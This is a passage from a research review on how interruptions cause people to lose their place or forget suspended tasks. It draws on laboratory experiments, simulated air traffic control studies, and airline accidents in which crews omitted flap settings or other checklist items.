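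This does not necessarily conflict with the finding that 2 seconds were enough in the Tower of London, because Hodgetts and Jones compared a pause with no pause, whereas Altmann and Trafton compared two pauses of equal length. Someone who has just lost sight of the game can probably still picture it for 2 seconds and think about what to do next. On the evidence so far, a brief chance to prepare helps, at least in a simple task, and the display helps most if it looks the same after the interruption. The experiments do not establish the best length for the pause.

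### Giving people a reason to memorise

People don't always use the time they have to prepare for an interruption. In the study by Trafton and colleagues, participants who had an 8-second warning showed signs of preparing less than half the time, possibly because they expected to find what they needed on the screen when they came back. According to the soft constraints hypothesis, which Wayne Gray and colleagues proposed in 2006, people look information up when that is easy and rely more on memory when looking it up takes time or effort.

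Morgan, Patrick and colleagues (2009), in *Improving Memory after Interruption*, tried to exploit this tendency in three experiments by making information harder to reach. According to Patrick, Morgan and Smy, in *Exploiting the Soft Constraints Hypothesis to Mitigate Interruption Effects*, this made people copying a visual pattern forget less after an interruption but take longer over the whole task.

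Morgan, Patrick and Tiley (2013), in *Improving the effectiveness of an interruption lag by inducing a memory-based strategy*, then combined a 5-second interruption lag with extra effort to consult information. Participants copied a pattern that was easy, moderately hard or very hard to consult. The lag helped more when the pattern was very hard to consult, which gave participants more reason to memorise it. With the lag, they resumed more of the interrupted trials and made more correct moves from memory. In a second experiment, eye tracking showed that participants in this condition also spent more of the lag looking at the pattern, and they did better on a test of what they had been about to do.

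Morgan and Patrick applied the idea to the Tower of Hanoi. In the condition where seeing the target arrangement took the most time and effort, participants had to move the mouse and wait 2.5 seconds each time. They planned more in their heads and needed fewer moves. Patrick and colleagues report that in problem solving, unlike copying, people also worked more efficiently after an interruption without losing time overall.

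A pause helps people who have some reason to use it. Making information hard to reach can provide that reason, but instructions or training might too. Workplaces should be cautious about restricting access to information, because people who rely on memory can remember wrongly, and in a hospital or a control room an easy second look may prevent the error.

### Resuming at the wrong step

Researchers usually calculate the resumption lag only from successful returns to the task. Monk and colleagues, for example, excluded clicks that departed from a student's usual order of steps. In their second experiment, these clicks were about 2% of first clicks after 3-second interruptions and 9 to 10% after interruptions of 23 seconds or more.

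Interruptions had no reliable effect on accuracy in the Tower of London, where the position of the disks shows how far the player has got. Many procedures have no such visible record of progress. Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick studied one in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* (2014). Participants repeatedly worked through seven steps in a fixed order, which they remembered with the word UNRAVEL, and each step required a different simple judgment. The computer interrupted them with a prompt to type a few characters. Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds doubled the rate of sequence errors, in which the person repeats or skips a step, and interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds tripled it. Participants had lost their place rather than simply become careless, since they were no more likely to choose the wrong answer within a step.

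*Opportune moments for task interruptions*, the 2025 article on how people keep their place, reports the same pattern with a six-step procedure. The final analysis included 42 students, who were interrupted for 2 or 4 seconds at a time. They took 1.86 seconds on a step after an interruption, compared with 1.31 seconds otherwise, and their rate of sequence errors was 7.3% instead of 1.5%. Other errors did not increase reliably. The screen showed the order of the steps whenever students had to act, but nothing marked the next one.

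Over a hundred interruptions, these figures amount to less than a minute of lost time and about six extra sequence errors. The lost time hardly matters in most work, but a skipped step can matter a great deal because it remains undone until somebody notices. The person who skipped it has no particular reason to check, as with the pharmacy technician who left out the sodium chloride.

The same experiment found no significant difference between 2-second and 4-second interruptions. This is weak evidence against an effect of length, because the sample was only large enough to detect large effects. The added delay did depend on when the interruption came. It was 0.64 seconds before the third step, compared with 0.49 before the second and 0.52 before the fourth. Students seem to have divided the procedure into two groups of three steps, and had the most difficulty when interrupted just before the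 last step of the first group. The usual memory account does not predict this, since it implies that finding one's place should get harder with every completed step.

### Becoming used to interruptions

Trafton and colleagues saw improvement in people without a warning, so frequent interruptions might become less harmful. Radović, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Opposite effects of interruption frequency on performance*, tested this with a five-step procedure and interruptions of 5 to 10 seconds, during which people sorted ten letters into vowels and consonants. The 89 participants, in four groups, each had between 24 and 214 interruptions.

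The group with the most interruptions resumed faster than the group with the fewest (1.68 seconds versus 2.34) and made fewer sequence errors (4% versus 13.7%). But it was slower when uninterrupted, taking 1.46 seconds per step versus 1.05. Lack of practice at uninterrupted work probably doesn't explain this, because another group with equally few uninterrupted rounds did not show the same slowdown. Radović and colleagues think that people who expect an interruption keep themselves ready for it, which helps them handle interruptions but hinders them when none comes.

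This may explain why earlier studies disagreed. As Radović and colleagues report, Monk found in 2004 that people resumed faster when interruptions came every 10 seconds than when they came every 30 seconds. Speier and colleagues, who measured performance on whole problems, found that people took longer and made more errors with 12 interruptions per problem than with 4. A short resumption lag is therefore not enough to show that someone is coping well, because the rest of their work may suffer.

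### How far the results apply to real work

The experiments that timed how long people took to resume a task used interruptions of less than a minute, many of them under 20 seconds. Monk and colleagues decline to draw conclusions about longer ones. Extending their curve to a ten-minute interruption would give a resumption lag of 2.2 seconds, which is hardly plausible for someone returning to a half-written report. After ten minutes, people probably have to reread and work out where they were, and a measure that stops at the first click would miss most of that effort.

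Most participants were students who had learned the task within about the previous hour, which could bias the results in either direction. Experienced workers know the sequence better and may have learned to manage interruptions, but they also have many similar past occasions to confuse with the present one. The effects of practice vary even in the laboratory, and Hodgetts and Jones found no reliable improvement over successive interruptions in most of their experiments.

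The tanks, the video recorder and the puzzle were also normally as the participants had left them, so the resumption lag included little or no time spent finding out what had changed. A controller returning to a traffic display has to check for changes as well as remember the plan, which may no longer be right.

The experiments were also harder than ordinary work because the researchers removed aids to memory. Trafton and colleagues moved the cursor to the corner of the screen after each interruption so that it could not mark the participant's place. Radović and colleagues excluded four people who had kept track of the next step by leaving their fingers on the right keys. Excluding them was reasonable in a study of memory, but at work this is a good way to keep one's place. Workers who are free to use such aids may lose their place less often than these participants did.

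Above all, unlike the aircraft technician, the participants had a computer to bring them back to the primary task, so they could not forget it altogether. In *EEG Correlates of Cognitive Dynamics in Task Resumption After Interruptions*, participants could sometimes decide when to resume, but the task was still there for them to return to.

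## Experiments on forgetting to resume at all

An experiment can show whether people forget a suspended task only if it lets them move on without resuming it, and few experiments do. Most of what psychologists know about forgotten intentions comes from a procedure that Gilles Einstein and Mark McDaniel published in 1990, and that procedure is not much like being interrupted.

### The standard task

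Participants rate a series of words (the ongoing task) and press a key whenever a target word appears. According to Dismukes, the first target typically appears 5 to 10 minutes after the instructions, and others follow at intervals ranging from under a minute to several minutes. The score is the proportion of targets for which participants press the key. Earlier researchers might have asked each participant to remind the researcher to make a phone call at the end of the session, which gives one observation per person. The newer task gives several, and participants miss targets often enough for researchers to compare conditions.

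In the standard task, the cue appears where the participant is already looking, but when an interrupted worker finishes a phone call, there may be nothing to remind them of the suspended job. Unlike the worker, the participant also never has to leave the ongoing task and find their place again, because pressing the key takes an instant and leaves nothing half done.

In Holbrook and Dismukes's *Prospective Memory in Everyday Tasks*, eight people with graduate training in psychology recorded their intentions for a week. Only 3 of the 69 intentions depended on a distinct event, as in the standard task. Another 20 were to be done at some point in a broad period, and one concerned an interrupted task. People recorded what struck them as noteworthy, so the counts do not show how often each kind of intention occurs, but they suggest that the standard task covers a small part of everyday remembering.

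### An experiment with nothing to bring people back

Dodhia and Dismukes (2009), in *Interruptions create prospective memory tasks*, tested three explanations for failures to resume: too little time to form an intention to return, no clear sign that the interruption is over, and new work that follows immediately. Their participants took a quiz much like an American university entrance test. They explained in a conference talk, *A Task Interrupted Becomes a Prospective Memory Task* (Dodhia and Dismukes, 2005), that the quiz had 20 blocks of 11 questions, each block on one subject, such as vocabulary or mathematics. In five of the blocks, a block on another subject, with a different background colour, suddenly replaced the questions. After this interrupting block, a screen reading "Loading next section" appeared for 2.5 seconds, as it did between ordinary blocks, and then the next block in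 the series began.

Participants had to press the back-arrow key to return to the unfinished block, and nothing on the screen prompted them to do it. They could press it at any time during the block that followed the interruption. They lost time if they pressed it at the wrong time, and they saw a message to hurry if they spent too long on a question. Dodhia and Dismukes call this a "garden path" because each task leads straight on to the next, as it often does in airline operations.

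They compared this baseline with four variations, each with different participants. Dismukes and Nowinski give the results:

| Condition | Change from the baseline | Proportion of interrupted blocks resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 0.48 |
| Reminder at the start | A 4-second message asking people to remember to return | 0.65 |
| Pause at the start | A blank screen for 4 seconds | 0.65 |
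| Signal at the end | The words "End of interruption" on the 2.5-second loading screen | 0.90 |
| Pause at the end | 8 to 12 seconds before the next block, with a countdown clock | 0.88 |

All four improvements on the baseline were highly statistically significant. Participants in the baseline condition forgot to return to interrupted blocks more than half the time, even though they understood that they should. They had practised doing so, and they described the rule correctly when questioned afterwards.

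The reminder at the start told people to return and delayed the interrupting task by 4 seconds, while the blank screen only delayed it. The two worked equally well, so the benefit apparently came from the delay, and the wording added nothing measurable. It is less clear how the delay helped. Dismukes and Nowinski think people used it to take in what the interruption meant and store something that helped them later, but the unexplained blank screen may simply have made the interruption more memorable.

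The signal at the end gives the cleanest comparison, because the loading screen lasted 2.5 seconds with or without it. It is also close to a prompt, because it told people that the interruption was over, though not that they should return to the earlier block. The 0.90 is therefore a measure of how well people do when they don't have to notice the end of an interruption themselves, and they still moved on to the next block one time in ten.

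With the long pause at the end, people had no such announcement and still returned 88% of the time. Dismukes and Nowinski had suspected that the ordinary loading screen gave people time to think but turned their thoughts to the next block. The clock showed people that there was no hurry. This comparison is a little less clean because the long pause added a clock as well as extra time.

Help at the start reduced forgetting by about a third, from 52% of interruptions to 35%. Help at the end reduced it by about four-fifths. People who had help only at the end were interrupted just as abruptly as those in the baseline condition, so in most of the baseline failures the intention must still have been in memory, and the participants needed an occasion to think of it.

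In an earlier poster with the same title as the talk, Dodhia and Dismukes (2003) also combined the two kinds of help. They report that the reminder at the start made a significant difference when the pause afterwards was 2.5 seconds, but not when it was 10 seconds. Perhaps the longer pause left few failures for the reminder to prevent. Another poster, *A Task Interrupted Becomes A Prospective Task* (Dodhia and Dismukes, 2003), compared interruptions by more quiz questions with interruptions by different work, such as anagrams. The proportion of tasks resumed did not differ significantly, but the different work also took longer, which could have hidden an effect of similarity.

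The baseline of 0.48 does not estimate how often people forget at work. Dodhia and Dismukes designed the quiz to remove everything that might remind participants of the unfinished block, whereas a worker usually has a reminder in view, such as an open document or a half-empty tray. However, the participants had explicit instructions to return and practice in doing so, which few workers get.

### When a pause makes forgetting worse

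Finstad, Bink and colleagues (2006) found in *Breaks and Task Switches in Prospective Memory* that pauses can also do harm. Their three experiments used the standard task, with four target words to watch for.

In the first, 83 students had an 8-second break before each of four blocks of judgments about words and pictures. They responded to 60% of the target words when the screen was blank during the break, and 75% when it showed a reminder about the target words. So the students had apparently not been using the free time to remind themselves. It made no significant difference whether the target was the 5th or the 20th item after the break.

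That experiment had no group without breaks, so it could not show whether an unfilled break was better than none. The other two experiments could, because only some students got breaks, in the form of a 10-second message after every 40 items telling them to rest briefly. Some students changed to a different kind of judgment from time to time. In the last experiment, with 87 students, those who had neither breaks nor changes of task responded to 84% of the targets. Those who had only one of the two responded to 76%, and those who had both responded to 60%. The second experiment, with 64 students, showed the same pattern with lower response rates, from 59% with neither to 30% with both, although its evidence about changing tasks was weaker.

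Ten seconds of rest did harm while 4 blank seconds helped in the quiz, perhaps because the quiz pause came just as something had happened that participants needed to act on later. The rest breaks came at arbitrary moments, with an invitation to stop thinking about the work. Dismukes describes another study in which breaks during the retention interval, before any target could appear, improved performance. A pause seems to help if it coincides with a reason to think about the intention, which people don't reliably do unprompted.

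Finstad and colleagues suggest that people put the whole task out of mind when they rest, and that the items on the screen later remind them of the ongoing task but not of the extra instruction that went with it. If so, a worker could return promptly to the main job and still forget a smaller intention attached to it, such as a promise to check one reading before finishing.

People can also forget an intention after remembering it. Dismukes describes an experiment in which participants noticed the cue but had to wait before acting on it. A delay of 5 seconds caused a small but significant drop in performance, and delays of 15 and 40 seconds did not reduce it further. In *Delaying Execution of Intentions*, McDaniel, Einstein and colleagues (2004) added interruptions to such delays. Finstad and colleagues report that a small blue dot in the corner of the screen was enough to overcome the harm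 from these interruptions.

### Skilled people in simulators

Quiz questions and word lists are simple, static tasks, and *Applying Psychological Science to Examine Prospective Memory in Simulated Air Traffic Control*, a review article, warns that results from such tasks may be hard to generalise to workplaces. Experimenting with interruptions in real aircraft would be unsafe, so the obvious alternative is to study professionals in a simulator.

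In a NASA study, *Effects of Modality on Interrupted Flight Deck Performance* (Latorella, 1998), fourteen working airline pilots flew approaches in a simulator that does not move. The experiment varied the modality of both the interruption and the task it interrupted, meaning the sense through which the pilot receives the information. Modality mattered in practice because data link sends controllers' instructions to the cockpit as text instead of speech. A text message may compete with reading a display more than with listening, and it may be easier to leave for later.

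Latorella observes that crews normally manage interruptions without consequence, which makes forgetting hard to study with professionals. Dodhia and Dismukes say they used a quiz because error rates in simulators are very low. If pilots forgot to resume after one interruption in a hundred, fourteen pilots with ten interruptions each would produce one or two lapses in total, far too few to compare kinds of interruption. A simulator study of this size is better suited to measuring delays and slips in procedure, which are more common than complete forgetting.

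An anaesthesia simulation that Dismukes describes had the same problem. Tobias Grundgeiger and colleagues interrupted each of 12 participants when they would normally have watched a nurse prepare a blood transfusion, to see whether they would still check that the nurse had verified the blood type. Those who did not let the interruption divert their attention seemed less likely to forget the check or make it late, but the sample was too small for statistical analysis.

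### Interruptions in simulated air traffic control

Researchers at the University of Western Australia compromised by training students to use a realistic simulator. Each participant looks after one sector of airspace on a screen. They accept aircraft entering the sector, hand over those leaving it to the next controller, and change the altitude of any aircraft that would otherwise pass too close to another.

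Michael Wilson and colleagues (2018) reported their first two experiments in *Remembering to execute deferred tasks in simulated air traffic control*. Participants had to remember to return later to a pair of aircraft and resolve the conflict between them, and to depart from routine when handing over a certain aircraft. According to Dolan (2018), in *Study shows how interruptions could screw up the prospective memory*, each experiment included 60 students and the interruptions lasted 27 seconds. During an interruption, participants saw a blank screen, did a demanding memory exercise or managed a second sector.

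Even a blank screen made people slower to return to the conflict. The two more demanding interruptions did not slow them any further, unlike the harder interruptions in the video-recorder and Tower of London experiments. But participants were more likely to miss the conflict altogether after managing a second sector than after looking at a blank screen, a difference that resumption lag alone would not have shown. Wilson and colleagues' statistical model of the response times suggested that people had forgotten the conflict in these cases and were not just very slow to return to it.

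The interruptions had no effect on the deferred handoff. Wilson, Strickland and colleagues (2019) examined that task more closely in *Prospective Memory Performance in Simulated Air Traffic Control*. They recruited 78 students and analysed data from 70. Each student completed 32 five-minute trials over two sessions. Once in each trial, a message beside an aircraft told the student to hand it over with an arrow key instead of the usual H key. Pressing H for that aircraft counted as an error.

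The message appeared 10 or 50 seconds before the point at which a 27-second interruption might begin. The aircraft was ready for handoff either as soon as the interruption ended or 40 seconds later, so the retention intervals were 37, 77 or 117 seconds. On half the trials there was no interruption, and the students carried on with their own sector for those 27 seconds.

Students made more errors as the retention interval grew longer. Interruptions made no difference, and neither did having more time before or after them, except by lengthening the total interval. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of an interruption runs from about a fifth lower odds of an error to about a quarter higher, which is narrow enough to be informative. Yet when asked afterwards which task the interruptions had made most difficult, 70% of the students named the deferred handoff.

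Having to remember the handoff also made students worse at their other tasks. They detected 82% of conflicts that overlapped with the retention interval and 88% of those that did not, and they took slightly longer over routine handoffs. Wilson and colleagues infer that the students were rehearsing the intention or checking whether each aircraft was the right one.

### Why the conflict suffered and the handoff did not

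The two studies disagree less than their headline results suggest, because interruptions did not impair the handoff in either one. The difference to explain is between the handoff and the conflict.

The content of the interruption can't be the whole explanation, because managing a second sector made people forget conflicts in the 2018 experiments, but the same kind of interruption didn't affect the handoff when Wilson and colleagues used it in 2019. Recovery time can't be the whole explanation either. In 2018 the handoff came about a minute after the interruption, so students might have had time to recover, but in 2019 it was just as reliable when it came immediately.

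Cues are a more plausible explanation. An aircraft that was ready for handoff flashed blue and the student had to click on it anyway, so they were already looking at the aircraft the instruction concerned, much as in the standard laboratory task. The aircraft was also on the display both before and after the interruption, so students may have tied the intention to its position and used the display as a reminder. Wilson and colleagues suggest both explanations, and add that detecting conflicts is more complex. Conflict detection is much more like the unfinished quiz block, because aircraft turn yellow only once they are already too close, and until then the student has to remember to look. Without a strong cue, students may have more easily confused the conflict they remembered with a second set of similar aircraft.

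The types of failure also differ. A student who pressed H had done the usual thing instead of the unusual one, and had left nothing undone. Returning to a conflict is closer to resuming an interrupted task, so the 2019 result is not good evidence that interruptions do not harm resumption.

That experiment also held the total time constant, since the interruption replaced 27 seconds of ordinary work. In many jobs an interruption adds to the wait, because the worker can't perform the deferred action until the interruption ends. If longer retention intervals cause forgetting, an interruption could cause it just by lengthening the interval.

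It is not certain that longer intervals generally increase forgetting. In an earlier air traffic simulation, Stone, Dismukes and Remington found no difference between intervals of one, three and five minutes. Wilson and colleagues point out that those participants held several deferred intentions at once, so each new instruction may have reminded them of the others. Dismukes lists further studies with conflicting results, including one in which people remembered to deliver a message equally well after ten minutes, two days and two weeks. That result is hard to explain if memory for intentions fades steadily. What people do during the interval probably matters more than its length, and Wilson and colleagues prefer the explanation that people find it hard to keep watching for the right moment.

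### How far students can stand in for professionals

The students in the 2019 experiment learned air traffic control from a website in about half an hour and then had two five-minute practice trials. They lost ten points for a missed handoff. Wilson told Dolan that expert controllers would forget far less often than the students did, and that confirming the findings with real controllers would be "a lofty goal". The error rates are therefore of almost no use for estimating how often real controllers forget.

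The comparisons between conditions are more likely to carry over, because they depend on whether a cue is present at the right time, and experts need cues too. Dismukes and Nowinski argue that expertise protects pilots well against forgetting facts and procedures but apparently less well against forgetting to act, and that it may contribute to some lapses. Students in the 2019 experiment may have had an easier job on this kind of task than a controller told to depart from routine, because they had to override a habit formed over a few hours of pressing H rather than one built up over years.

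## Airline accidents after a forgotten checklist item

Setting the flaps for take-off is one of an airline pilot's most practised habits. Flaps extend from the back of the wing and slats from the front to give extra lift at low speed, and an airliner that takes off without them may be unable to climb. Pilots set both with one lever before take-off and confirm the setting on at least one checklist. If they forget, a warning should sound when they open the throttles. In three accidents, at Detroit in 1987, Dallas in 1988 and Madrid in 2008, the crews left out this step and did not notice the omission during their checks, and the warning did not sound.

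### Northwest 255

Northwest Airlines flight 255 left its gate at Detroit for Phoenix on the evening of 16 August 1987. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, used the flight recorders to reconstruct the next 13 minutes in its *Aircraft Accident Report* (1988).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:32 | The aircraft leaves the gate, and a minute later the crew start the engines. |
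| 20:34:50 | A controller clears them to taxi and tells them to expect runway 3C, which is not the one they had planned for. |
| 20:35:43 | The controller gives them a route and a new radio frequency. The first officer repeats the route but does not change frequency. |
| 20:35:55 | The first officer turns to the new recorded airport information. |
| 20:36:37 | Two brief remarks in the cockpit concern take-off speeds and trim, both items on the taxi checklist. |
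| 20:37:08 | The captain asks whether they can use 3C, the shortest runway, and the first officer looks up the weight limit. The captain misses a turn. |
| 20:42:11 | The tower controller sends them onto the runway to wait. |
| 20:44:04 | The controller clears them for take-off. |
| 20:44:21 | Engine power rises, but the autothrottle, which controls power automatically, does not engage until 20:44:38. |
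| 20:45:05 | The stall warning starts as the aircraft leaves the ground. |
| 20:45:25 | The recording ends. |

The aircraft hit a light pole 2,760 feet beyond the runway and crashed. Of the 155 people on board, only a four-year-old child survived, and two people on the ground also died. The flap lever had been in the "up" position since the gate. The NTSB calculated that with only the slats extended, the aircraft would have cleared the pole by hundreds of feet.

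At Northwest, the first officer normally set the flaps once the aircraft had started to taxi and was clear of the parking area, and did not have to tell the captain. On this flight, the first officer was copying down the airport information at that point, and then had to check the runway. By the time he had finished, the aircraft was well past the place where he normally moved the flap lever. He may have assumed he had already moved it, as he always did, or he may have deliberately put it off in case the new runway required a different setting. The NTSB could not determine which.

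The flaps were the first item on the taxi checklist, so the checklist should have caught the omission. But the captain never called for the checklist, and the first officer did not ask about it. The NTSB pointed out that the other checklists before take-off each had a natural starting signal, such as the closing of the cabin door, the start of the last engine or the arrival at the runway. Crews could start the taxi checklist at any time while taxiing, and they usually finished it within the first minute or two. In terms of memory theory, the taxi checklist had a weak cue, and after a few minutes the surroundings made it seem already done.

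Another clue was that the autothrottle failed to engage, because the crew had not selected take-off mode, which was also on the taxi checklist. They corrected the mode while accelerating down the runway, apparently without connecting the problem with the checklist.

The take-off warning did not sound because part of the warning unit had no electrical power. Somebody may have opened the circuit breaker, or it may have tripped or failed to conduct, but the damage was too severe for investigators to tell which. The unit had a fault light, but a loss of incoming power did not trigger it.

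### Spanair 5022

In Madrid on 20 August 2008, the crew of an aircraft of the same type set the flaps correctly for one departure and forgot them for the next. The times below come from *Accident involving a McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82 (MD-82) aircraft, registration EC-HFP*, the final report by CIAIAC, Spain's air accident investigation commission.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:13:57 | The aircraft is starting to taxi, with the flaps at 11 degrees. |
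| 13:24:57 | A controller clears it for take-off. |
| 13:26:27 | The crew report a problem and leave the runway. An air temperature probe is overheating. |
| 13:42 | The aircraft reaches a parking stand, with the flaps still at 11 degrees. |
| 13:54 | A technician proposes to disconnect the probe's heater and let the aircraft go. The captain agrees. |
| 14:08:43 | The crew begin the checklists for a second departure. |
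| 14:12:08 | They start the "After Start" checklist. After eight of its nine items, the captain tells the first officer to request permission to taxi. The ninth item is flaps and slats. |
| 14:14:33 | The aircraft starts to taxi, with the flaps at 0 degrees. |
| 14:15:56 | The crew read the taxi checklist but leave out the take-off briefing at the end, which covers the flaps. |
| 14:22 | The first officer reads the final items and gives the flap setting as "eleven". |
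| 14:23:19 | The crew release the brakes. |
| 14:24:14 | The stall warnings start. |
| 14:24:24 | The aircraft hits the ground, having climbed no higher than 40 feet. |

Of the 172 people on board, 154 died. The return to the stand broke the crew's routine, and they then began a new flight in a cockpit they had already prepared once. They used the wrong frequency to request permission to start the engines, which CIAIAC took as a sign that they had not prepared the cockpit again. They had also set the flaps about an hour earlier and could easily have mistaken that memory for a more recent one.

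The missing cue was probably a spoken request. Spanair pilots told investigators that the first officer normally moved the lever when the captain asked for flaps, after the ground crew had signalled that the area was clear. A colleague described this captain as "the kind of pilot who asked for flaps". This time the captain asked for permission to taxi instead. The first officer seems to have been preoccupied with whether the autothrottle would work with the probe disconnected, which he raised repeatedly before take-off.

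The "After Start" checklist should have caught the omission, but the flaps were its last item. Research after the Detroit accident had recommended putting critical items near the start of a checklist, so that crews would complete them before any interruption. Two later checks also failed. The crew skipped the briefing, perhaps because they had held one during the first taxi. When the first officer said "eleven" at the final check, the gauge almost certainly showed zero, and the captain was looking outside to line the aircraft up with the runway.

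CIAIAC could not establish why the take-off warning was silent. *Lift Deficit* (Lacagnina, 2012) reports that investigators suspected a relay that turns off the probe's heater and enables the take-off warning when the aircraft is on the ground. A fault in this relay could therefore cause both an overheated probe and a silent warning. If the relay did fail, disconnecting the heater removed the only visible sign of the fault. The evidence for this is weak, however. Boeing knew of 88 cases between 2000 and 2008 in which replacing the relay had fixed an overheated probe, a failed warning or both, and only four of these involved both. The two problems may have occurred together more often, since crews who noticed a hot probe may not have tested the warning.

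### Five accidents out of 27

The NTSB found crew error to be a cause of 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001. In five of these, according to Dismukes in *Concurrent Task Management and Prospective Memory*, the accidental omission of a normal step played a pivotal role. Loukopoulos, Dismukes and Barshi (2009) repeat the count in *Hidden Complexities of Cockpit Operations* and add that the crews did not catch the errors. The five accidents happened at Detroit, Dallas, LaGuardia, Houston and Little Rock.

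Delta Air Lines flight 1141 crashed at Dallas-Fort Worth on 31 August 1988, again with the flaps and slats retracted, and 14 of the 108 people on board died. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* to the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), described how crews can fall into answering checklist items by rote, giving the expected reply without looking. At the public hearing, two of the crew recalled instances of this. The switch that triggered the take-off warning worked only intermittently. Three weeks before the crash, mechanics had replaced a warning horn that was weak and intermittent, but investigators could not tell whether they had checked the rest of the system. After the Detroit accident, the FAA had written a bulletin telling its inspectors to review these warnings, but the office responsible for Delta did not receive it until the day before the crash.

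The LaGuardia accident involved a different step, switching on the electric heating that keeps ice from blocking the pitot tubes, which measure airspeed. According to the NTSB's *Runway Overrun Following Rejected Takeoff, Continental Airlines Flight 795*, the crew of an MD-82 left this heating off in snow on 2 March 1994. Their airspeed indicators gave false readings, and the captain abandoned the take-off when the aircraft was going too fast to stop on the runway. It came to rest on a dike with its nose over the mud of Flushing Bay, and 30 people had minor injuries. The NTSB recommended that pitot heating come on automatically, so that pilots would not have to remember it.

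A Continental DC-9 landed with its wheels up at Houston in February 1996. The crew had failed to switch the hydraulic pumps to high pressure during the descent, so neither the landing gear nor the flaps extended. Nobody died. An American Airlines MD-82 landed near a thunderstorm at Little Rock in June 1999 and ran off the end of the runway, killing 11 people. The crew had not armed the spoilers, wing panels that rise on landing and press the aircraft's weight onto its wheels so the brakes can grip.

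In these last two accidents, the NTSB also blamed the crew for continuing the approach, in one case when it was too fast and unstable and in the other despite severe thunderstorms. Whether the omission was pivotal in them is therefore partly a matter of judgement, and without them the count would be three out of 27. The Madrid accident is not in the count because it happened outside the United States and after 2001.

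### The warning as a last defence

In January 2008, the crew of a CRJ200 regional jet in the American Midwest also forgot to set the flaps. According to Dean and Pruchnicki (2008), the captain called for flaps and the taxi checklist as the aircraft began to move, then realised that the controller's instructions would send them the wrong way. He stopped the aircraft and interrupted the first officer's checklist to sort out the route. Neither pilot went back to the checklist. When they reached the runway, the controller cleared them to take off immediately. As the first officer advanced the throttles, the "config flaps" voice warning sounded, and the captain aborted the takeoff at about 30 knots.

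Dean and Pruchnicki compare this event point by point with Detroit and argue that the working warning was the only difference. This is slightly overstated, because the regional jet's captain called for the taxi checklist and nobody at Detroit did, but the comparison shows how much can depend on the warning. In *The Perils of Multitasking*, Loukopoulos, Dismukes and Barshi (2009) found more than 50 American incident reports of attempted take-offs without flaps from a single decade, and in many of these events the horn had alerted the crew.

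A crew can avoid a crash after taking off without flaps, even if the warning horn fails. Loukopoulos and colleagues quote a captain who took off without flaps in 2005. At 100 to 150 feet, he felt the control column shake, which warns of a stall. The first officer noticed the problem and extended the flaps in time. Back at the gate, the crew found that the circuit breaker for the warning horn had tripped.

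In that event, and at Detroit, Dallas and Madrid, the crew didn't know that their take-off warning wasn't working. The warning is silent when nothing is wrong, so pilots can discover a failure only by testing it. After Detroit, the manufacturer advised airlines to test it before every flight, but Lacagnina reports that Spanair required the test only before the first flight of the day. The Madrid crew had probably done the test that morning in Barcelona. Even a test before every flight would miss a failure that happened after the test.

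A sound has an advantage over the crew's own checks because people don't have to look for it. Before the regional jet's take-off, the first officer read out "Takeoff config okay", a message that should appear on a display when the flaps are set correctly. The message wasn't there, but he later said he thought he had seen it. In a report that Loukopoulos and colleagues quote, a Boeing 757 captain remembered looking at the gauge, touching the flap lever and saying "flaps 5" before a take-off with the flaps at 1. At Detroit, two Northwest pilots who watched flight 255 take off mistakenly told investigators that its flaps were extended.

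### Interrupted tasks and broken sequences

Three of these crews clearly stopped partway through a task they had begun or called for. The regional jet's captain broke off the taxi checklist, and the Madrid captain cut short the "After Start" checklist. The captain in the 2005 report had called for the taxi checklist and then became confused about the route, and a problem with the cabin call chime later interrupted the checklist before take-off. At Madrid the interruption came from within the crew, who moved on to the next step in getting under way instead of setting the flaps. They never returned to the "After Start" checklist but kept preparing to leave, so they resumed the overall job at the wrong step.

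The Detroit accident is harder to classify. The first officer was busy with other work when he would normally have set the flaps, but there is no evidence that he had started setting them. The two remarks about speeds and trim might mean that the pilots were about to start the taxi checklist when the question about the runway came up, or equally that they thought they had finished it and were updating the figures.

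At LaGuardia, the first officer left the cockpit for just over a minute to look for ice on the wings. The NTSB timeline places this break in the routine between the two engine starts, and nothing shows that it stopped him from switching on the pitot heat. At Dallas, the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *The Nation* (1988), the pilots chatted with a flight attendant for 13 minutes just before take-off. The conversation may have distracted them, but it is not evidence that they suspended the task of setting the flaps and forgot to return to it.

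Two further events are reasons not to blame interruptions or postponed tasks too readily. Loukopoulos and colleagues describe a crew at Birmingham, England, who put off setting the flaps in February 2009 because of slush. They remembered the flaps but forgot an ordinary step, setting the stabiliser trim that balances the aircraft for take-off, perhaps because they were concentrating on the flaps. At 155 knots they found that they couldn't lift the nose. In the other event, the 757 captain reported no interruption, only a long taxi and a wait of a few minutes, with "no rush at all".

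In most of these events, the usual order of work changed or the usual signal for a step was missing. This fits the idea that habits depend on cues and that an implicit intention is easy to lose without its cue. It is a weaker claim than saying that interruptions cause such accidents, and it is harder to disprove, because an investigator who looks for something unusual before a take-off will nearly always find it.

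### What the accidents leave unknown

The recordings are better evidence of how an omission goes unnoticed than of how it begins. At Madrid, investigators could compare the spoken "eleven" with the zero on the data recorder, but no recorder shows what a pilot meant to do. Dean and Pruchnicki write that both first officers in their comparison "obviously" decided to delay the flaps, although the NTSB could not establish this for Detroit, even with the recording. Interviewing survivors doesn't necessarily help. The three Delta pilots told the NTSB they were sure the flaps and slats had been out, as the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported, yet none specifically remembered setting them.

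Knowing the outcome also makes ordinary events look like causes. The NTSB considered that none of the distractions at Detroit was extraordinary and that the crew had handled such circumstances successfully before. A Flight Safety Foundation article on a study of 19 accidents argues that other skilled crews who knew only what the accident crews knew at each moment would be vulnerable to similar errors. This argument is useful against blaming individuals, but testing it also requires examining flights that ended well, which accident files leave out.

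The same gap weakens any claim that interruptions make crews forget the flaps. If nine departures in ten included an interruption, investigators would expect to find one before nine accidents in ten even if interruptions did no harm. This is a serious problem because observers on normal flights have found that interruptions are common.

The figure of five in 27 has the same limitation. It is a share of accidents, not a rate of forgetting per flight or per interruption. It also depends on how well the warnings worked, because a crew that forgets the flaps but hears the horn, as the regional jet's crew did, isn't counted. A fleet with less reliable warnings would have more such accidents even if its pilots forgot no more often.

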